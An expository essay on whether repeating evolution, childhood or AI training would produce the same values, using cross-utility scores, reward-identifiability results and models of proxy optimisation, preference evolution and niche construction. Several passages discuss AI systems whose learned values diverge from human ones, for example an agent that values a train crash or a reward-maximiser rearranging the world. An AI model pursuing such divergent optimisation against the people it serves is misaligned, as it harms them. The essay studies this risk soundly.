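# Would Re-running Value Formation Give the Same Values?

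## The question and the distinctions it needs

Value formation is the process by which an agent comes to care about some outcomes more than others. In people, it happens through genes, upbringing and culture. In artificial intelligence (AI) systems, it happens through training, which repeatedly adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs score well. Every person and every trained system results from one run of such a process, and the question is whether another run under similar pressures would have led to similar values. This is partly a question for biology and partly one for computer science. It also matters for ethics, because the answer affects how far people should trust a process just because it once produced values they share.

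The question became a practical one in arguments about AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems whose aims suit the people who live with them. In one such exchange, optimists pointed out that few people try to have as many descendants as they can, even though evolution selects for reproductive success, and that few would choose to spend their lives with an electrode stimulating their brain's reward circuits. Human values look like the by-product of a mismatch between what a process scores and what the agents inside it come to care about. Alignment researchers call such a mismatch an inner alignment failure and usually treat it as a danger. The optimists argued that because nothing else is known to have produced human values, engineers might study how to bring about another such mismatch with equally congenial results.

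The sceptical reply was that nothing had ever aimed at human values, so there was no reason to expect a second run of the process that formed them to produce the same ones.

### Three conjectures about a second run

A value set is what an agent would steer the world towards if it could, written as a utility function U where a formula is needed. A re-run repeats a value-forming process with the same rules and pressures but a different start or different chance events. Fitness is reproductive success in evolution, and in a simulation or training run it is the score that determines which agents survive.

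The sceptic conjectured that many sets of values would lead to similar fitness, and perhaps even similar behaviour, under the conditions in which human values formed. For example, a forager who shares food out of affection and one who shares it for the sake of her reputation may raise equally many children, and an observer who saw only the sharing could not tell them apart. This is called underspecification, which means that several solutions satisfy training or selection equally well but differ in other ways.

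Underspecification alone is harmless, because the two foragers might go on to build much the same world. The sceptic therefore needed a separate conjecture, that the best world by one value set can be close to worthless by another. Let w1 and w2 be the worlds that the agents of two runs make, and w0 some baseline world. The approval that run 1's agents would give to run 2's world is then

C = [U1(w2) − U1(w0)] / [U1(w1) − U1(w0)]

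The cross-utility score, C, is 1 when run 1's agents like the other world as much as their own, 0 when they like it no better than the baseline, and below 0 when they prefer the baseline. The worry is that C could be near 0 for two equally fit value sets.

The remaining conjecture is that small differences between runs compound as the runs proceed. Agents change their surroundings, which then affect which later agents are selected and what they learn. Biologists call this niche construction. If two runs begin to differ slightly, their agents build slightly different environments, which may push the runs' values further apart. Starting both runs under the same pressures would then not be enough to produce the same values, since later pressures are partly a product of the run. But feedback can also damp differences, and the conjecture holds only if it amplifies them.

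The sceptic raised all this as a worry and had no data, but he suggested running a toy evolution twice and checking how far the inhabitants of one run would approve of the other's world. Not everyone accepted the picture of values behind his worry. One reply was that a mind made of many bargaining parts can tolerate a lot of variation in the strength of each part.

The phrase "similar values" is also ambiguous. Parents in both runs may love their own children, and described that way, their values match. But their utility functions over worlds differ, because parents in the first run want one set of children to flourish and parents in the second run want another. Likewise, an AI training process that faithfully copied the human tendency to care about one's own kind could well produce systems that care about AI systems. The cross-utility score would reflect this difference, but a questionnaire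 asking each population whether it loved its children would not.

### Fitness, reward and learned values

Discussions of evolved motivation often confuse fitness, the reward function and learned values, and a sweet tooth illustrates the difference. Ancestors who ate ripe fruit when they were hungry presumably had greater fitness, meaning they left more offspring than those who ignored it. Their descendants have a crude circuit that becomes active when the body is hungry and the taste buds send the right signal. This circuit is part of the reward function, the rule that scores an agent's experiences and so drives its learning. If lollipops are the only sweet thing a child ever eats, she comes to like lollipops, which none of her ancestors ever saw. That liking is a learned value. The same circuit would have led her to like chocolate if she had eaten only that, and might have led her to like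 electrical stimulation of her taste buds if she had received it from infancy.

So a reward function can stay exactly as it was while the values that grow from it change with experience. Researchers disagree about how to describe the gap. For some, the objective built into the reward circuit is its own activation, and a person who declines to spend her life stimulating it has come out misaligned with it. Others object that there was never such an objective to miss: natural selection preserved the reward signals that raised fitness given how animals actually responded to them, and animals did not respond by maximising the signals. The second description seems to me-

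rit more weight, since it spares anyone from having to decide what a brain circuit is really for. Either way, an experimenter who finds equal fitness in two runs has not yet measured a reward function, and one who finds identical reward functions has not yet measured values.

### Which process runs again, and what differs

The sceptic was thinking of the evolution of a species, while the optimists were thinking mostly of learning within one lifetime and of AI training that might resemble it. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023), interviewed Quintin Pope, a leading shard theory researcher, and introduced shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Someone who holds this view can grant that a second run of evolution would produce different values, because re-running evolution could change the reward circuits themselves,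 whereas re-running a childhood keeps them nearly fixed.

| | Evolution of a species | Development of an individual | Training of an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Gene frequencies | Connections in a brain | Numerical weights in a network |
| What drives the change | Differences in fitness, along with chance | Reward circuits and other learning mechanisms | A reward function or error measure that engineers choose |
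| Initial conditions | Founding genes | Genome and state at birth | Starting weights |
| Chance events | Mutations, accidents | Illnesses, chance meetings | Order of the data, random trial actions |
| Changed pressures | New predators or climate | A different upbringing | Different data or scoring |

The evidence is also very uneven. Human evolution has happened once. Childhood has happened billions of times, but children share most of their genes and much of their surroundings, so they are poor substitutes for independent re-runs. AI training can be repeated whenever someone pays for another run.

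Initial conditions are the state from which a run starts, and chance events happen during the run. An experimenter can separate them by founding several populations from the same stock, so that if the populations drift apart, their founding genes cannot be the reason. If she uses different stocks and the populations end up alike, the pressures have overridden the initial differences. In machine learning, initial conditions and chance events often vary together, because a single number, the seed, commonly fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Either can produce path dependence, in which the final state depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the pressures.

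Changing the pressures is different from re-running value formation, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating the two as the same. If two children grow up under different customs and end up with different values, that result is compatible with complete determinism, in which each set of customs always leads to the same values. It shows that pressures matter, but not whether the same pressures could have led to different values. A thought experiment in which someone grows up with the rewards for spiders and small furry animals swapped has the same limitation, because the swap changes the reward function. The sceptic spoke of "similar" pressures, which could cover both re-runs and changed pressures, so experimenters have to specify which they used.

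### Formation, reflection and optimisation

Differences in values at the end of a run may not last, because agents can learn more, notice contradictions in what they want, and revise their values. Philosophers use "values on reflection" to mean the values an agent would endorse after a suitable process of this kind, though what makes a process suitable is a hard question.

People easily confuse two claims. Value fragility is the claim that if two agents have slightly different values on reflection, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will be of little value to the other. Non-convergent reflection is the claim that agents with slightly different psychologies will still have at least somewhat different values after reflection. Either could be true without the other. Value fragility could be true alone if a wide range of psychologies led to the same values on reflection, but any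 values that did remain distinct called for wildly different worlds. Non-convergent reflection could be true alone if small psychological differences survived any amount of reflection but led to worlds that everybody liked well enough. Both claims must be true for it to follow that ordinary people, who differ a little in psychology, should by default be unenthusiastic about one another's ideal futures.

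Two runs can diverge at formation, when the agents first acquire their values; at reflection, when they revise them; and at optimisation, when they act on them with great power. A difference at formation may disappear at reflection, or it may stay hidden until optimisation. Suppose one run ends with agents who want the greatest total happiness and another with agents who want the greatest average happiness. As long as the number of people is fixed, total happiness is the average multiplied by a constant, so the two groups rank every option identically and no test of their choices could tell them apart. Once they can decide how many people there will be, the first group welcomes any additional life with more happiness than unhappiness in it, other things being equal, and the second welcomes only lives happier than the current average.

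Powerful agents might never optimise for their reflective values. An AI system that would have settled on making staples after long thought may already be turning everything into paperclips, and humans have reason to care about what it is doing now. Agents also might not optimise to an extreme. An agent might get almost everything it wants from a small share of the available resources, or have to share power with agents that want something else. It is unclear whether an outsider's values would be better satisfied in a world of many such agents than in a world with a single ruler, because agents that can make binding agreements might merge their aims and behave much like one agent.

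### What "fragile" leaves open

Some critics object that the debate over whether values are fragile has no answer as it stands. Fragility is a sensitivity, and a sensitivity needs a perturbation (what changes, and by how much) and a dynamics (what then happens to the world). I think a little arithmetic-

al example bears them out.

Two runs' agents can give each other's worlds different cross-utility scores. Suppose a world has one unit of resources to divide between two goods, in amounts x and y, and the baseline is an empty world with value zero. Run 1's agents need both goods and value the product xy, so they divide the resources equally and reach a value of 0.25. Run 2's agents care only about x and spend everything on it. Since y is zero in run 2's world, its score by run 1's values is 0. Run 1's world scores 0.5 by run 2's values, because it gives run 2's agents half of what they could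 have had.

The two runs could instead differ only in how they weight the two goods. Both value each good by the square root of its amount, so returns diminish, but one run uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other reverses them. Each run's agents then give the other's world a score of about 0.92, so this difference in weights does much less damage than the missing ingredient did.

There is a general result behind the milder case. Suppose that U1 and U2 never differ by more than ε on any possible world. Run 2's agents choose w2, which by U2 is at least as good as w1. Moving from U2 to U1 can cost at most ε on each of the two worlds, so

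U1(w2) ≥ U1(w1) − 2ε

Run 1's agents lose at most 2ε, however hard run 2's agents optimise. Value sets that are close in this sense are not fragile when ε is small relative to what is at stake. But two value sets that differ by a single omitted ingredient can look close in a verbal description and be far apart by this measure. So whether values are fragile depends on which notion of distance fits the process that produced the difference.

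The dynamics matter just as much. Suppose the agents who care only about x are content with any division that gives x at least 0.6, and that they pick one of these divisions at random. Run 1's agents then give the resulting world an average score of about 0.59, up from 0, although nobody's values have changed.

In a re-run, the changes to the values are whatever the process produces when its starting conditions or luck vary. Many ingredients may go missing, or the weights may only shift slightly. Proving that a utility function with one term left out leads to disaster does not show that a second childhood, or a second training run, would leave out a term.

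## Why equal fitness can leave values undetermined

Selection acts on values only through what they lead an agent to do. Suppose that environment e occurs with probability p(e), and that an agent with utility function U responds to it with the behaviour b(U, e). Its expected fitness is then

F(U) = Σ p(e) × [fitness of b(U, e) in environment e]

where the sum runs over all environments. Two utility functions that produce the same behaviour wherever p(e) is above zero have the same F, however much they disagree about environments that never occur. The same is true of training that scores an AI system's outputs. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, made the point about AI agents that compete to be copied: whatever objectives the builders gave them, "selection acts only on what the agent does".

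Suppose some foragers live on wild fruit, and every fruit supplies one unit of sweetness and one of calories. A forager who values sweetness and another who values calories would pick the same fruit and raise the same number of children. As long as fruit is their only food, we couldn't tell them apart by watching them.

The example works only if sweetness and calories match exactly or almost exactly. If one valley has sweet berries with hardly any calories, the forager who values sweetness will fill up on them and go hungry, and selection will favour the forager who values calories. The ancestral environment can therefore narrow the range of equally fit values considerably, depending on how often the things an agent might value occurred separately.

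### What behaviour reveals about reward

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. Usually, the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′) when it takes action a in state s and moves to state s′. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by a factor γ, which is less than 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total of these discounted rewards.

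Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms in 2000 for inferring a reward function from an agent's behavior. They started from the condition that in every state, the observed action must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any alternative. Many reward functions satisfy this condition. A reward of zero everywhere does, because every action then ties for best, and so does a reward of 1 for whatever the agent did and 0 for anything else. Even perfect observation of a perfect agent therefore cannot single out one reward function.

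Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no choice. Nor does potential-based shaping, as Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. To shape a reward function, one assigns each state a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. A forager might get a bonus for approaching a tree and pay it back on walking away. Over two steps the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

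The middle terms cancel, and on a long path the term containing γ shrinks towards zero. Every path from the same starting state therefore gains the same constant, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of these paths does not change in any environment. These differences don't affect the cross-utility score either, because its subtractions remove any constant and its division removes any multiplier.

Other differences in values have no effect on behavior until the environment changes. Suppose digging turns up a tuber half the time and a truffle the other half. One forager values each at 1, and another values tubers at 2 and truffles at 0. Digging is worth 1 on average to both, so both prefer it to picking berries, which they value at 0.5. If they move to a wood where digging turns up only truffles, the first forager will keep digging and the second will pick berries instead.

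Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, called this kind of change S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. They proved that such a change cannot be detected from the average future reward of each action, or from anything calculated from those averages. This matters when someone infers a reward function in one environment and uses it in another. If an action has different consequences in the two environments, a redistribution that is undetectable in the first can give the action any expected reward in the second. This result requires that reward can vary with the outcome of a step, because if reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute.

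Skalse and colleagues also ranked kinds of evidence by how much they leave open about an agent's values. An agent that always chooses optimally reveals which actions are best but not by how much. One that errs more often when less is at stake also reveals how much better they are, so its mistakes make its values easier to identify. Data from several environments can remove ambiguity that no amount of data from one environment could. By the same reasoning, a species that has lived in forests and deserts and survived famines should have fewer equally fit value sets open to it than one that has always lived in the same forest.

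### Distances between reward functions

To compare the reward functions of two runs, a researcher needs a measure that ignores the harmless differences. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) replaces each reward function with a standard version that all its shaped variants share, then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen collection of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a later family of distances whose standard versions also cancel S′-redistribution in a given environment.

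The distance depends heavily on the choice of steps. Over ancestral fruit, sweetness and calories rise and fall together, so ρ is 1 and the distance between the two foragers is 0. Over foods that are half purely sweet and half purely nourishing, in equal amounts, ρ is −1 and the distance is 1. A researcher who computed the distance only over situations that arose during the run would report that the two runs produced identical values.

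### When sweetness and calories come apart

Suppose the foragers' descendants learn to manufacture food. They have 10 units of resource, and each unit can make either 10 units of sweetness with no calories or 10 units of calories with no sweetness. Those who value sweetness make 100 units of it, so their world scores 100 by their own values and 0 by the values of those who value calories. The world made by those who value calories likewise scores 0 by the values of those who value sweetness. With an empty world as the baseline, the cross-utility score is 0 in both directions, even though the two populations' ancestors were equally fit and behaved identically.

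Moral theories seem to follow a similar pattern. In an essay on whether arguments about misaligned AI also apply between humans, Carlsmith cited the writer Scott Alexander's observation that rival moral systems agree about ordinary cases because people built them to fit those cases. They all recommend giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. Alexander suggested that, taken to extremes, one system would fill the universe with drugged rats and another with people singing hymns in enormous jewelled cubes.

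The defender of the optimists' view who proposed swapping the rewards a child gets from spiders and from small furry animals was more cheerful. He expected an ordinary person and one with swapped rewards to get along mostly fine, and to agree that one part of the galaxy would have bunnies and another part spiders.

If the two populations in the fruit example made that bargain and divided the 10 units evenly, each would get 50 of the good it wants. That is 50% of its maximum utility if utility is proportional to quantity, and about 71% if utility is the square root of quantity, since √50/√100 ≈ 0.71. The table gives the calorie-lovers' utility, as a percentage of their maximum, for different shares of the resources. The last column covers the case where they want 30 units of calories and no more.

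| Share of resources | Proportional | Square root | Satisfied at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 100% |

The top row is the same whatever the shape of utility. Diminishing returns make a small share more valuable, but they don't help a population that gets no share, and a bargain gives a share only to parties with something to offer or withhold. The agents of two separate runs never meet, so no bargain between them has shaped the world that either run's agents judge. Humans and AI systems do share a world, and there the reply depends on humans keeping enough power to be worth bargaining with, or on the AI systems caring somewhat about them. Even a little care may be enough. With square-root utility, a ruler who gives up 1% of the resources loses about 0.5% of her maximum utility, while the recipients get 10%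 of theirs.

Whether each side prefers an even split to a coin toss for everything depends on how its utility grows with quantity. If utility is proportional to quantity, the two options are worth the same. With square-root utility, both sides prefer the split. If utility grows with the square of the quantity, the split gives each side only 25% of its maximum, and both prefer the coin toss. The reply also assumes that neither side minds what the other does with its share. A person who counts every spider anywhere as a loss equal to the gain from one bunny would see no net value in a galaxy divided equally between bunnies and spiders.

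The two people in the thought experiment agree about nearly everything else, which supports the reply. Suppose each person values ten goods, each by the square root of its quantity, and nine of the goods are the same for both. If each spends equally on all ten of her own goods, each gives the other's world a cross-utility score of 0.9 without any bargaining. This result also depends on diminishing returns. If each instead valued a weighted sum of the goods and gave the most weight to the good that the other does not value, she would spend everything on that good and the score would be 0.

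Carlsmith raised a related difficulty for people who think that only AI values are dangerous. The usual argument for value fragility sets no minimum on how much values must differ to be dangerous, so it seems to apply to most humans too. A common answer is that people's selfish wants saturate, leaving plenty of resources for aims they share. Carlsmith asked why, if saturation makes humans safe for each other, engineers could not make an AI's values saturate too.

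### Extreme optimisation of a nearly right utility

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when leaving something out of a utility function does serious harm. In the paper's model, a human cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy utility function that includes only some of them. The human always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

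Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes, so the optimisation would not have converged. In the sweetness-lovers' factory, for example, calories fall to their minimum of zero.

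Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may not be disastrous, so the main theorem adds two conditions. The first, compactness, is that for any level of human utility, the feasible worlds at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if the world keeps changing in one direction, it eventually becomes either infeasible or bad. The second is that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. Under both conditions, fully optimising the proxy brings human utility to or below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Compactness is also necessary, in that without it someone could construct an incomplete proxy that avoids this outcome.

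Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argued that compactness is the wrong condition. He considered a world with two goods, x and y, where true utility is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best world within this constraint has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. An optimiser that maximises only x ends with about 4.25 of x and no y. Compactness holds, but someone who starts with 2 of each, for a utility of 4, still ends up slightly better off, because y cannot fall below zero. Someone who starts with 3 of each, for a utility of 6, ends up clearly worse off.

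An agent who values both goods gives the x-only world a cross-utility score of about 0.09 when the baseline is the poorer starting point and about −2.7 when it is the richer one. The values and the worlds made from them are the same in both calculations, so the scores differ only because the baseline changed.

Neth also objected that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although single-minded optimisation can plainly do harm even when utility has one. He proposed a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when the present world has more than the minimum amount of some good that the proxy omits, and every feasible world with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with the first theorem, this implies that full optimisation of the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they are now. Actual Balance is easier to apply to re-runs than compactness,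 because it depends on whether the missing good matters so much, by the judges' own values, that nothing feasible could make up for losing it.

Two runs can also differ in how they trade off the same values. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that care about every attribute humans care about but trade them off differently. In one example, an AI system runs a restaurant and wants both to serve many meals and to satisfy its customers. Cheaper ingredients mean more meals but less satisfaction. Every combination on the edge of what the budget allows is the best one by some utility function that rises with both meals and satisfaction, even the combination that gives customers no satisfaction. More generally, an optimiser that cares about all the right things may still push human utility down to a given level if and only if some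 world on the edge of what is feasible is that bad for humans.

Cross and colleagues also considered value functions that agree with human values almost everywhere. For example, a railway junction with two trains and two switches has four possible settings, which humans value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. An agent that agrees about the other three but values the crash at 1 will crash the trains. The researchers also proved a stronger result for worlds described by continuous quantities. However small the permitted rate of disagreement and the permitted error elsewhere, some value function stays within both limits but is highest at the world humans value least.

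This does not contradict the 2ε bound in the previous section, which requires the two value functions to be close on every possible world. At the railway junction they differ by a full point on the crash. Selection cannot guarantee closeness on every world because it acts only on situations that arise. If no train ever crashed in the ancestral environment, a preference for crashes could survive.

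Cross and colleagues acknowledged that an existence proof does not show how likely an outcome is. They thought that under a strict test the most natural value functions would probably be well aligned with human ones, and that the value function in their own proof, which has a thin spike of value at the worst possible world, was not a natural one. Calculating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing the distribution from which the agent's values come. Re-running the process many times and recording the resulting values would provide an estimate of that distribution.

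*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures, in bits, how much information an AI system's reward function carries about what its designer wants. Under the conditions it sets, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes tends to cause catastrophe unless that amount of information is impractically large. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because doing great damage takes skill. For example, an untrained robot falls over, whereas a superintelligent one with an arbitrary reward function rearranges the world to maximise its reward. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

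The measure also applies to re-runs, though Marklund and colleagues did not use it that way. One run's values can carry information about another's only through what the runs share, such as their pressures and founding stock. In the fruit example, these shared factors don't even determine whether agents value sweetness or calories. If the shared factors pass on only a few bits, powerful agents from one run have little to steer them towards worlds that the other run's agents would like.

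### Models in which selection favours particular preferences

In some economic models of how preferences evolve, however, selection can rule out a great many preferences, and sometimes appears to settle on one kind. People in these models inherit preferences, act on them in encounters with others, and have more or fewer offspring depending on the material results.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) allows every possible preference over the outcomes of a game and varies whether players can recognise each other's preferences. When opponents can see what a player wants, her preferences affect their behaviour as well as her own. For example, a person known to resent being cheated may never have to act on her resentment, because others avoid cheating her. Stable outcomes are then efficient, meaning that the players get as much fitness as the game allows when both use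 the same strategy. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, where neither player could raise her own fitness by acting differently. Selection can therefore act on more differences between preferences when they are visible, but it still acts through what people do, including how they respond to each other's preferences.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, reached a more specific answer for hidden preferences. They supposed that like meets like more often than chance would predict, as happens among relatives. Let π(x, y) be the fitness a person gets from playing x against someone who plays y. The preference that selection favours in their model is

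U(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

The second term is what she would get if the other person acted as she does, so κ measures how much she acts on something like the golden rule. In a stable population, κ equals the degree to which people tend to meet others like themselves.

A prisoner's dilemma shows how different preferences can be equally fit. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a person gives weight κ to the payoff she would get if the other player acted as she does, and weight 1 − κ to her actual payoff. Against a cooperator, she values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 4(1 − κ) + κ, or 4 − 3κ. She therefore cooperates if κ is at least 1/3, and the same threshold applies against a defector. If a carrier of a rare trait has a one-in-two chance of meeting another carrier, selection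 favours a κ of 1/2. But a person with a κ of 0.4 also cooperates every time, as does one who enjoys cooperating and cares nothing for material results, so all three are equally fit in this game.

Alger and Weibull's stability result has the same limit, since it establishes the favoured preference's stability only against rivals that would behave differently. Across a wide enough range of games, people with a κ of 0.4 would behave differently from people with a κ of 0.5, and to that extent selection fixes something more general than a single habit. But π counts each person's own offspring, so two runs that converged on the same κ could still produce people who disagree about whose children should flourish.

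### A lineage that divides its behaviour

Brennan and colleagues applied a model that Brennan and Lo published in 2011 to AI agents that face conflicts between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In each generation, every copy of an agent faces the same situation, and the environment rewards one of the two actions. Copies that take the rewarded action reproduce, and the others leave no offspring. If the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations, a single copy does best by always choosing the task. But a lineage in which every copy does that dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct.

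If a share f of the lineage chooses the task, the environment rewards the task with probability p, and each successful copy leaves m copies, the average growth rate is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Expected logarithmic growth is greatest when f equals p. The fastest-growing lineage sends 80% of its copies to the task and 20% to conduct, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. A lineage that sends 95% to the task falls behind by about 0.14 units of logarithmic growth per generation, so after ten generations it is typically about a quarter of the first lineage's size.

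This implies strong convergence across re-runs, because the best division is unique for every situation that occurs, and lineages that learn can reach it from different starting points. Suppose one lineage begins as though it had seen the environment reward the task in one of ten generations, and another as though it had seen this in nine of ten. After 1,000 further generations in the same situation, with the environment rewarding the task in 800 of them, simple counting brings the lineages to 79% and 80%. Counting also ignores the order of rewards, so there is no path dependence in this respect. Order does matter for learners with limited memory, because they follow whatever environment they met most recently. All of this assumes that the agents' actions do not affect how often the environment rewards each action.

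Lineages can converge on the same behaviour even if their agents have different values. In one lineage, each agent might be indifferent and choose at random. In another, each might develop a lasting love of tasks or of rules, with chance deciding which. Agents in a third might care about the lineage's survival and choose at random for its sake. In all three lineages, 80% of the copies go to the task, and the lineages grow at the same rate.

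Agents with equal fitness but different values would start to behave differently if their risks were no longer shared. When each copy faces its own independent situation, a lineage grows fastest by always choosing the task, because failures no longer hit every copy at once. Agents who care about the lineage and understand the change would switch to always choosing the task, while indifferent agents might keep tossing coins and agents who love rules would keep following theirs. The model's formula for lost growth also weights each situation by how often it arises. A disagreement about situations that never arise has no weight. One confined to situations that arise once in a thousand generations has a thousandth of the weight it would have if they arose every generation, unless the lineage commits every copy to an action that the environment then fails to reward.

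## When agents shape the environment that shapes them

The lineages that settled on sending 80% of their copies to the task could not change how often the environment rewarded each action. Agents that do change their environment may make repeated runs diverge, as the sceptic conjectured. A short calculation shows how strong the feedback would have to be for that to happen.

Let d be the difference between two runs in some measure of their agents' values, such as the weight they give to sweetness. Selection that the runs share pulls both populations towards the same optimum, which removes a fraction s of the difference in each generation. Meanwhile each population alters its environment in its own way, and the gap between the altered environments adds a fraction f. From one generation to the next,

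d → (1 − s + f) × d

The table shows how an initial difference changes over 200 generations when s is 0.10. The last column is for two runs that start identical but pick up a small random difference in every generation. It gives the typical gap between them after 200 generations, as a multiple of the random difference added in a single generation.

| Feedback f | Factor per generation | Initial difference after 200 generations | Gap from chance alone |
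|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.02 | 52 times as large | 261 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | unchanged | 14 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | about 1/28,500 as large | 3.2 |
| −0.05 | 0.85 | practically zero | 1.9 |

These numbers illustrate that feedback compounds a difference only if it is stronger than the selection the runs share, but they aren't estimates for any species. Negative feedback speeds up convergence. For example, if one population's taste for berries leads it to strip the berry bushes, the taste is less advantageous there than in the other population, and selection brings the two populations' tastes back together.

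The difference also can't grow forever. If the feedback weakens as the runs separate, so that f = 0.12/(1 + d²), the difference levels off at about 0.45, where f has fallen to 0.10. Initial differences of 0.01 and 0.001 both level off there, the smaller one about 116 generations later. The direction of the initial difference determines which population ends up with the greater taste for sweetness.

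### Chaos, alternative stable states and drift

Runs can end far apart for different reasons. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow quickly and the process never settles. If a number x between 0 and 1 changes at each step to 4x(1 − x), two sequences that start a millionth apart are typically unrelated after about 20 steps. Over a long period, though, both sequences spend the same proportion of their time in each part of the range. If values formed chaotically, a population would come to disagree with its own descendants about as much as with the population of another run.

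The sceptic had in mind runs that settle on different values, which requires alternative stable states. A ball on a ridge may roll into either of two valleys, and a small push will not then move it to the other. Neutral drift is more like a ball on a flat floor, which stays wherever the last push left it. The table's f = s row describes neutral drift, where the typical gap grows with the square root of time.

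An experimenter could tell these processes apart by nudging a run slightly. A run in a stable state returns to it, a drifting run stays where the nudge put it, and a chaotic run takes a different path. Repeating the run many times from the same start would also help, because alternative stable states produce clusters of outcomes and drift produces a smooth spread.

### Practices that change which genes pay

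The standard models of niche construction began with *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 1996). It modeled two genes, one that changed a resource in the environment and another whose fitness depended on that resource. *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 2001) replaced the first gene with a practice that children learn from their parents.

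Suppose the practice is keeping cattle, which a share x of the population does, and the resource is milk. The amount of milk, R, is the average of x over the last n generations, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The gene has two versions, A and a. The fitness gain is εR for people with two copies of A, ε(1 − R) for people with two copies of a, and ε√(R(1 − R)) for people with one of each, where ε is the strength of the effect. The model doesn't include values, but A could stand for an inherited liking for milk.

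When R is 0.6 and ε is 0.3, two copies of A give a fitness of 1.18, one copy about 1.15 and no copies 1.12. When R is 0.4, the order reverses, because selection switches direction at R = 0.5.

If children copy their parents without bias and nothing else affects fitness, x stays at its starting value. A population where 51% keep cattle therefore ends with everyone carrying A, and one where 49% do ends with nobody carrying it. An initial gap of two percentage points in a practice produces a complete difference in an inherited liking. This amplification comes from a threshold rather than a feedback loop, since the gene has almost no effect on who keeps cattle and the gap in the practice never grows.

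Bias in what children copy can remove this dependence on starting conditions. If the children of mixed couples take up cattle-keeping only a quarter of the time, the practice dies out unless everyone follows it at the start. R then falls to zero and a replaces A. Such a bias can outweigh natural selection. In one of Laland and colleagues' cases, a practice that raised fitness to 1.1 lost to a rival that lowered it to 0.9, because three-quarters of the children of mixed couples adopted the rival. If the bias is very weak and milk is plentiful at first, A spreads before it declines. In a small population, chance may eliminate a while A is spreading, which leaves the population with A permanently.

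When outside selection also acts on the gene and some children abandon their parents' practice, the model can have two stable end states. The position of the boundary between them depends on n, the number of past generations whose practices still affect the resource. This lag also explains the evolutionary inertia and momentum that Laland and colleagues reported in 1996. Because the environment still reflects what earlier generations did, selection may keep favouring a trait after the practice that favoured it has declined.

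Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1999), in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology*, let the resource renew and run down by itself as well. If a fraction k₁ of it carries over between generations, the practice contributes k₂x and outside processes contribute k₃, the resource settles at

R = (k₃ + k₂x)/(1 − k₁)

With k₁ = 0.5, k₂ = 0.4 and k₃ = 0.1, A wins if more than 37.5% of people keep cattle. With k₁ = 0.8 and k₂ = k₃ = 0.1, R cannot fall below 0.5, so A wins in every run where anyone keeps cattle. Runs are more likely to give the same result when the environment depends less on what their agents do.

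Laland and colleagues give the examples of dairying, which probably selected for adults who can digest milk, and yam farming in West Africa, where clearings left standing water that bred malarial mosquitoes, which favoured the sickle-cell gene. Biologists still argue about whether niche construction needs a theory of its own. In *The Niche Construction Perspective* (2014), a debate between an advocate and sceptics, both sides accept that standard evolutionary theory already allows for organisms that modify their environments.

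### A preference that selection leaves free

Mating preferences come closer to being values. *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits* (Lande, 1981) considers species whose males contribute only genes, and Mark Kirkpatrick analysed a similar case with a simpler genetic model in 1982. In both models, every female mates and raises the same number of young whichever male she chooses, so her preference has no direct effect on her fitness.

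Say the preference is for long tails. Natural selection pulls the average tail length z towards an optimum θ, while females pull it towards the length y that they prefer on average. The two pulls cancel when

y = (1 + α)z − αθ

where α is the strength of natural selection relative to female choice. If α is 0.1 and the optimum is 0, tails that are 1 unit too long are in balance when females prefer 1.1, and tails that are 5 units too long are in balance when females prefer 5.5. There is a whole line of such equilibria, and selection does not favour one point on it over another.

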